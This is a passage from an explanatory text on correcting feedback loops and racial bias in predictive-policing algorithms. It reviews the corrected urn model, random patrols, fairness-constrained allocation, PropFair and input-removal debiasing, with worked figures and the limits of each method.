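Call data leave out most of the crimes that officers discover themselves, but for ordinary crime this removes little of the data. In the 2011–12 survey for England and Wales, police had themselves discovered only about 4.5% of the crimes they knew about. Relying on calls would, however, remove nearly all the data on drug possession.

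Using a call log doesn't correct for victims who never phone. An analyst could divide the number of calls by a reporting rate from a survey, but would again have to find a rate for each street.

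## Correcting the learning rule

Even if police knew the reporting rate on every street, patrols would still add records wherever officers went. Several researchers have therefore tried to change how a system learns from its own patrols or how it divides them between places.

### The corrected urn

In the two-district urn model, officers discover more incidents in the red district partly because they go there more often. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by making each discovery count for less where patrols are more frequent. When an officer discovers an incident, the program draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is a different colour from the first.

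Let x be the red share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer patrols the red district. If officers discover an incident on 50% of visits to the red district and 40% of visits to the blue one, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are:

- red: x × 0.5 × (1 − x)
- blue: (1 − x) × 0.4 × x

Both contain x × (1 − x), which cancels out when we compare them. The chance that a new record is red is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 55.6%, whatever the current share of patrols:

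| Red district's share of patrols | New records that are red, uncorrected | New records that are red, corrected | Discoveries the correction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 60% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 91.8% | 55.6% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 55.6% | 2% |

As new balls outnumber the original ones, the patrols settle at about 56:44, the ratio of the crime rates. By a rough calculation, an urn that starts at 60:40 has a red share of about 57% after 1,000 patrols and 56% after 10,000. Without the correction, the figures were 69% and 77%.

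As the last column shows, the more lopsided the patrols are, the more data the program throws away and the longer it takes to recover. The program could instead keep every discovery and divide it by the probability that officers patrol that district on a given day. A discovery then counts as about 1.1 in a district that officers visit on 90% of days and as 10 in one they visit on 10% of days. Survey statisticians use the same weighting, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people were more likely than others to be in the sample.

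Residents' reports don't need this filter because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues also give more weight to reports from the district without a patrol. By the arithmetic above, filtering the discoveries is enough, and doing both would divide the patrols slightly too evenly (about 54:46 if discoveries and reports have equal weight).

The researchers tested the correction only in simulations, with crimes generated from estimates of drug use in Oakland. In one test, the urn started with 609 balls for the first area and 7 for a randomly chosen area, although the estimates implied that the first should get only 61% of patrols. The corrected urn appeared to converge on that share. The researchers then filtered the data going into PredPol's published model without changing the model. Its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio but were still noisy.

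### What the correction needs

To correct the learning rule, police would have to know how likely each place was to get a patrol each day and which records came from patrols. The software's patrol plan is a poor substitute for those probabilities if officers ignore it, as many did in Los Angeles. Delhi's control room did not store the positions of its vans. As for which records came from patrols, PredPol's automatic data feed included both victims' reports and incidents that officers had reported.

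Every place also needs some chance of a patrol. A system that always marks the twenty cells with the highest predicted rates gives those cells a patrol probability of 1 and the rest 0. The filter would then discard every discovery in the marked cells, and patrols would make none elsewhere. In their simulation of PredPol, Ensign and colleagues avoided this by choosing the area to patrol at random each day, in proportion to the predicted rates.

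The weighted estimate is also unreliable when the probability of a visit is very small. Suppose officers visit a cell on 1% of days and discover an incident on 5% of visits. Daily visits would turn up about 18 incidents a year. With visits on only 1% of days, the weighted estimate of that number would be zero in about five years out of six and at least 100 in the others. It would be right on average but useless for ranking cells in any one year. Ensign and colleagues worked with two areas at a time and acknowledge that there might be technical difficulties with more.

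The correction also assumes that officers discover the same proportion of crime wherever they patrol. If the two districts had equal crime, but officers searched more people in the red one and so found something on 50% of visits there, compared with 40% in the other, the corrected urn would still settle at 56:44 because of the extra searches.

The correction also cannot make up for crimes that victims do not report. In the earlier example of two places, all the records come from victims, so the filter has nothing to remove. Allocating patrols in proportion to the records would still give the place with 59% of the burglaries only 42% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solutions might fail if reported and discovered incidents do not follow the true crime rates.

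This limits where the method is useful. It would barely change a map of burglaries, since officers discover so few of them. It would change a map of drug possession much more, but the number of drug discoveries depends heavily on whom officers choose to search.

### Random patrols

If police chose where to patrol at random, the feedback loop would disappear, as it does when the officer in the urn model tosses a coin. For example, a department could reserve one patrol in ten for randomly chosen cells and compare areas using only what officers found on those patrols.

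That might work for offences that officers can see or search for, but hardly for burglary or car theft. In the Foothill division of Los Angeles, police recorded 5.6 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles a day across some 5,300 cells. At that rate, a twenty-minute visit to a random cell would coincide with one of these crimes roughly once in 68,000 visits, or once every nine years at twenty visits a day. Officers would discover more than this, because many crimes go unrecorded and they might notice a forced door some hours later, but still far too few to rank cells.

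Random patrols also take officers away from places where they could prevent more crime. If officers stop and search people on these patrols, residents of quiet streets bear some of the burden of collecting the data. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018), which uses predictive policing as an example, gives another reason why real systems seldom explore this way: decision makers may care more about this month's results than about better information later.

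### Learning while allocating officers

An algorithm can also try to learn from ordinary deployments. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) imagine a department that divides its officers among districts every day, where each officer catches one offender if any are left. If ten officers go to a district with seven offenders, the department learns that there were seven. If there were fifteen, it learns only that there were at least ten, which statisticians call a censored observation.

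The algorithm has to allocate police to catch as many offenders as possible while keeping an offender's chance of being caught roughly equal across districts. Ensign and colleagues instead aimed to send police in proportion to crime. Suppose one district has ten crimes every day, while another alternates between five and fifteen. Both average ten, so proportional allocation gives them equal numbers of officers. If both get ten officers, and each officer can catch one offender a day, an offender's chance of being caught is 100% in the first district but averages 83% across days in the second.

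Elzayn and colleagues prove that an algorithm that makes no assumptions about how crime varies needs an extreme amount of exploration to guarantee nearly equal chances. Two districts might look the same on ordinary days and differ only on rare days with an enormous number of crimes. To rule that out, a department would have to repeatedly send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents, which no real police force could do.

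They get round this by assuming that the daily number of crimes in each district follows a Poisson distribution with a fixed average. The counts on ordinary days are then enough to estimate how often extreme days occur. The algorithm starts with equal numbers of officers in each district and repeats three steps:

1. Record how many offenders the officers caught in each district.
2. Estimate each district's average number of crimes, allowing for the censored days.
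3. Calculate the best allocation that keeps the chances of being caught within a set tolerance, and use it the next day.

If the new allocation would leave a district with no officers, the algorithm repeats the previous one so that it keeps learning about every district.

The team proved that this method converges, then tested it in a simulation based on crimes recorded in 21 Philadelphia police districts from 2006 to 2016. With 500 officers, it settled on an allocation well before the end of the 2,000 simulated days. It underestimated crime in every district, but by such similar proportions that this hardly affected the allocation.

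Requiring fairness barely reduced the number of offenders caught in these simulations. With only 50 officers, the department could keep offenders' chances of being caught in different districts within 10 percentage points of each other without catching fewer offenders overall. But the districts together averaged 564 recorded crimes a day, and each simulated officer always found an offender, so 50 officers would catch about 50 offenders under almost any sensible allocation.

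Under the opposite assumption, that officers stop people at random, an offender's chance of being caught depends only on the number of officers per resident. To give offenders in every district the same chance, police must then be allocated by population, regardless of crime, whereas sending every officer to the district with the highest crime rate would catch the most offenders. With 21 districts of equal size, exact fairness could in the worst case reduce the number caught to one twenty-first of that maximum. Real policing lies somewhere between the two assumptions, and officers may target their stops better in some districts than in others.

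The simulation treats recorded crime as the truth, so it leaves out unreported crime. It also assumes that patrols deter no one. *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (2020) drops the second assumption and lets crime in each district depend on how often police have patrolled it before. Its algorithms still approach the results of the best fixed allocation, but slowly. The total shortfall can grow with the number of days to the power of two-thirds, so, ignoring some smaller terms, halving the guaranteed average daily shortfall takes eight times as many days. This is a mathematical result, with policing as an illustration.

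*Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) goes further and attributes feedback loops to the standard used to judge such algorithms. The usual standard compares an algorithm's choices with alternatives under the conditions it met. The paper argues for one that also accounts for how different choices would have changed those conditions.

### Equal patrols for each group

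Another approach leaves the records unchanged and restricts who receives the patrols. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), by Mohler, Raje and colleagues, adds a penalty to the self-exciting model. This is the study by PredPol's co-founders that the company did not give to its customers.

The ordinary model chooses its parameters to maximize the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the predicted rates fit the recorded crimes. The new model instead maximizes

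log-likelihood − χ × F

where F measures how unequal the patrols are and χ sets how much that matters. To calculate F, the program works out the average share of each racial group that lives in the day's hot spots. It then squares the difference between each pair of groups and adds up the results.

For example, suppose a city has 10,000 white and 5,000 Black residents, and its hot spots contain 200 white and 300 Black residents on an average day. The shares are 2% and 6%, so F is 0.04², or 0.0016. F would be zero if the shares were equal. To let training reduce F, the model estimates each cell's background rate from its past crime and its number of white, Black and Hispanic residents. It can then raise or lower the predictions for cells where a particular group lives.

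The team trained both versions on crimes recorded in Indianapolis in 2012 and tested them on crimes recorded there in 2013. Each day the models chose 50 cells of 300 by 300 metres for each of four offences (aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft). Without the penalty, Black residents would have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents even more. With the penalty, patrol per person would have been close to equal, except that Black and Hispanic residents would still have received 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary.

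The penalized model's hot spots captured 23% to 71% less recorded crime than the ordinary model's, depending on the offence, but still 6 to 15 times as much as random cells. Because accuracy was measured against recorded crime, some of the loss could reflect the removal of bias.

The paper presents its goal as similar to that of Ensign and colleagues, who wanted to match patrols to true crime rates. But F depends on where people live and includes no estimate of true crime. The two goals are the same only if crime is equally common where each group lives.

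Suppose two groups of equal size live in separate areas. The first area has 60% of the burglaries but only half of the records, because its residents call the police less often. A model that divides patrols by the records will send half to each area. F is then zero, so the penalty does not correct the error. If residents of the first area began to report burglaries as often as everyone else, the records would give the correct 60:40 split, and the penalty would push the patrols back towards 50:50.

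Mohler and colleagues recognise this conflict. They suggest the penalty may help when biased arrests have inflated a group's crime figures, but that it would take police away from victims when the group really suffers more crime. Deciding which case applies requires evidence from outside the model.

A department can also impose equality as a fixed limit. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, describes a method for this and gives a hypothetical example in which perfect equality reduces the payoff from 30 crimes to 17. He expects similarly large losses in many places. He thinks a more realistic use would be to ensure that a prediction system does not worsen existing racial disparities.

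In *FASE*, Barman, Barman and colleagues (2026) concluded that fair allocation of patrols alone does not remove the bias caused by feedback. They simulated six rounds of patrols and retraining in Baltimore, using a program that kept the ratio of patrols between minority and other areas within about 3% of equality. The share of crimes that patrols detected still differed between the two groups of areas by around 3.5 percentage points, and those detections became the next round's training data.

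Adding synthetic records has also had limited success. Barman and Barman (2026) used a neural network to generate records that would balance the training set. In their simulations, this shifted some detections between areas but did not eliminate the disparity.

### PropFair

PropFair, described in *Counterfactually Fair Dynamic Assignment* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2023), is designed to estimate the true level of crime behind the police data. It uses a causal model in which each police beat has a hidden level of criminal activity. That level and the number of officers affect both arrests and "concerning" crime, while the size of the minority population affects arrests. The program estimates the hidden levels from past data on the other quantities, then allocates officers to minimize concerning crime.

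Semsar and colleagues simulated two beats and ten officers for 100 days. Beat 1 had a criminal activity level of 0.3 and was 80% minority, while beat 2 had a level of 0.7 and was 20% minority. They found that allocating officers by past arrests sent too many to beat 1, and allocating them by past crime sent too few. PropFair came closest to the best possible allocation, with about 4.5 officers in beat 1. That is more than beat 1's share of criminal activity, because PropFair allocates officers to reduce crime as much as possible, not in proportion to crime.

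The simulated data came from the same causal model that PropFair uses, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. Two of these are that criminal activity does not respond to short-term changes in patrols, and that minority population affects arrests but not the recording of concerning crime. If victims in one beat seldom called the police, PropFair could underestimate crime there. The comparison also seems to have used the uncorrected urn, so it does not show whether PropFair is better than the corrected one.

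Mashiat and colleagues also obtained deployment figures from Chicago through freedom of information requests and combined them with public data on crimes, stops and arrests. They used the combined data to check that the model was plausible and to see where its allocations would have differed from the actual ones. Nobody knows the true level of crime in each beat, so the data cannot show which allocation matched it more closely. But most corrections for feedback need deployment figures of this kind, and the requests show that outsiders can sometimes get them.

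### Removing inputs linked to race

Developers sometimes try to make a model fairer by deleting race from its inputs. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested this with crime rates for wards in Bristol, England. One of their models made larger errors in wards with many Chinese residents than in wards with few, by about 13 crimes per 1,000 people. Removing all the data on race and religion barely changed this gap, because other inputs, such as figures on pupils and jobs, carried much of the same information.

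They also tried four standard methods of rebalancing the training data, such as duplicating records from under-represented wards or giving them more weight. When the models used data from 2016 to 2021 to predict crime in 2022, a gap shrank by more than a quarter in only three of the results, and in some it grew. For one model, giving more weight to under-represented wards increased the gap for Chinese residents from 14 to 20 crimes per 1,000.

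Bo and colleagues partly blame changes that made the past a poor guide to 2022, including the pandemic lockdowns and a new policy on free school meals. Their fairness measure compares predictions with official crime figures, so even a method that closed the gap would not have corrected for uneven reporting.

A test on ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's patrol system, was closer to everyday policing. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) worked with the models that four US police agencies were using. Two of the five researchers were SoundThinking employees. The team's program measures how much each input contributes to the predictions and how strongly it correlates with the race or ethnicity of local residents. It deletes inputs whose combined score on the two measures is too high, retrains the model and repeats, stopping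 early if accuracy falls by more than 10%.

The deleted inputs often included poverty, household income and the share of rented homes. Accuracy on the last six months of data did not change significantly in any of the four cities. However, the researchers had first added extra census data to the models to give the method more to remove, so the result is weaker evidence of how much the agencies' own models depended on such inputs.

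Unchanged accuracy may also mean that the patrols would go to much the same places. Einarsson and colleagues raise this possibility, since other inputs, such as past calls for service, could carry the same information as the ones they deleted. They did not report how patrols would change for each racial group, and they tested the retrained models only on stored data. They acknowledge that calls are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend on trust in the police.

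Some of ResourceRouter's working features address over-patrolling more directly. A 15-minute timer limits each visit, and the system then blocks the box for a while so that officers have to go elsewhere before returning. This spreads patrols among the chosen boxes but does not send officers to places the model has left out. The system also logs when and where officers patrol, which is part of what a department would need to filter discoveries as Ensign and colleagues propose. Einarsson and colleagues say the two methods are compatible but did not test them together.
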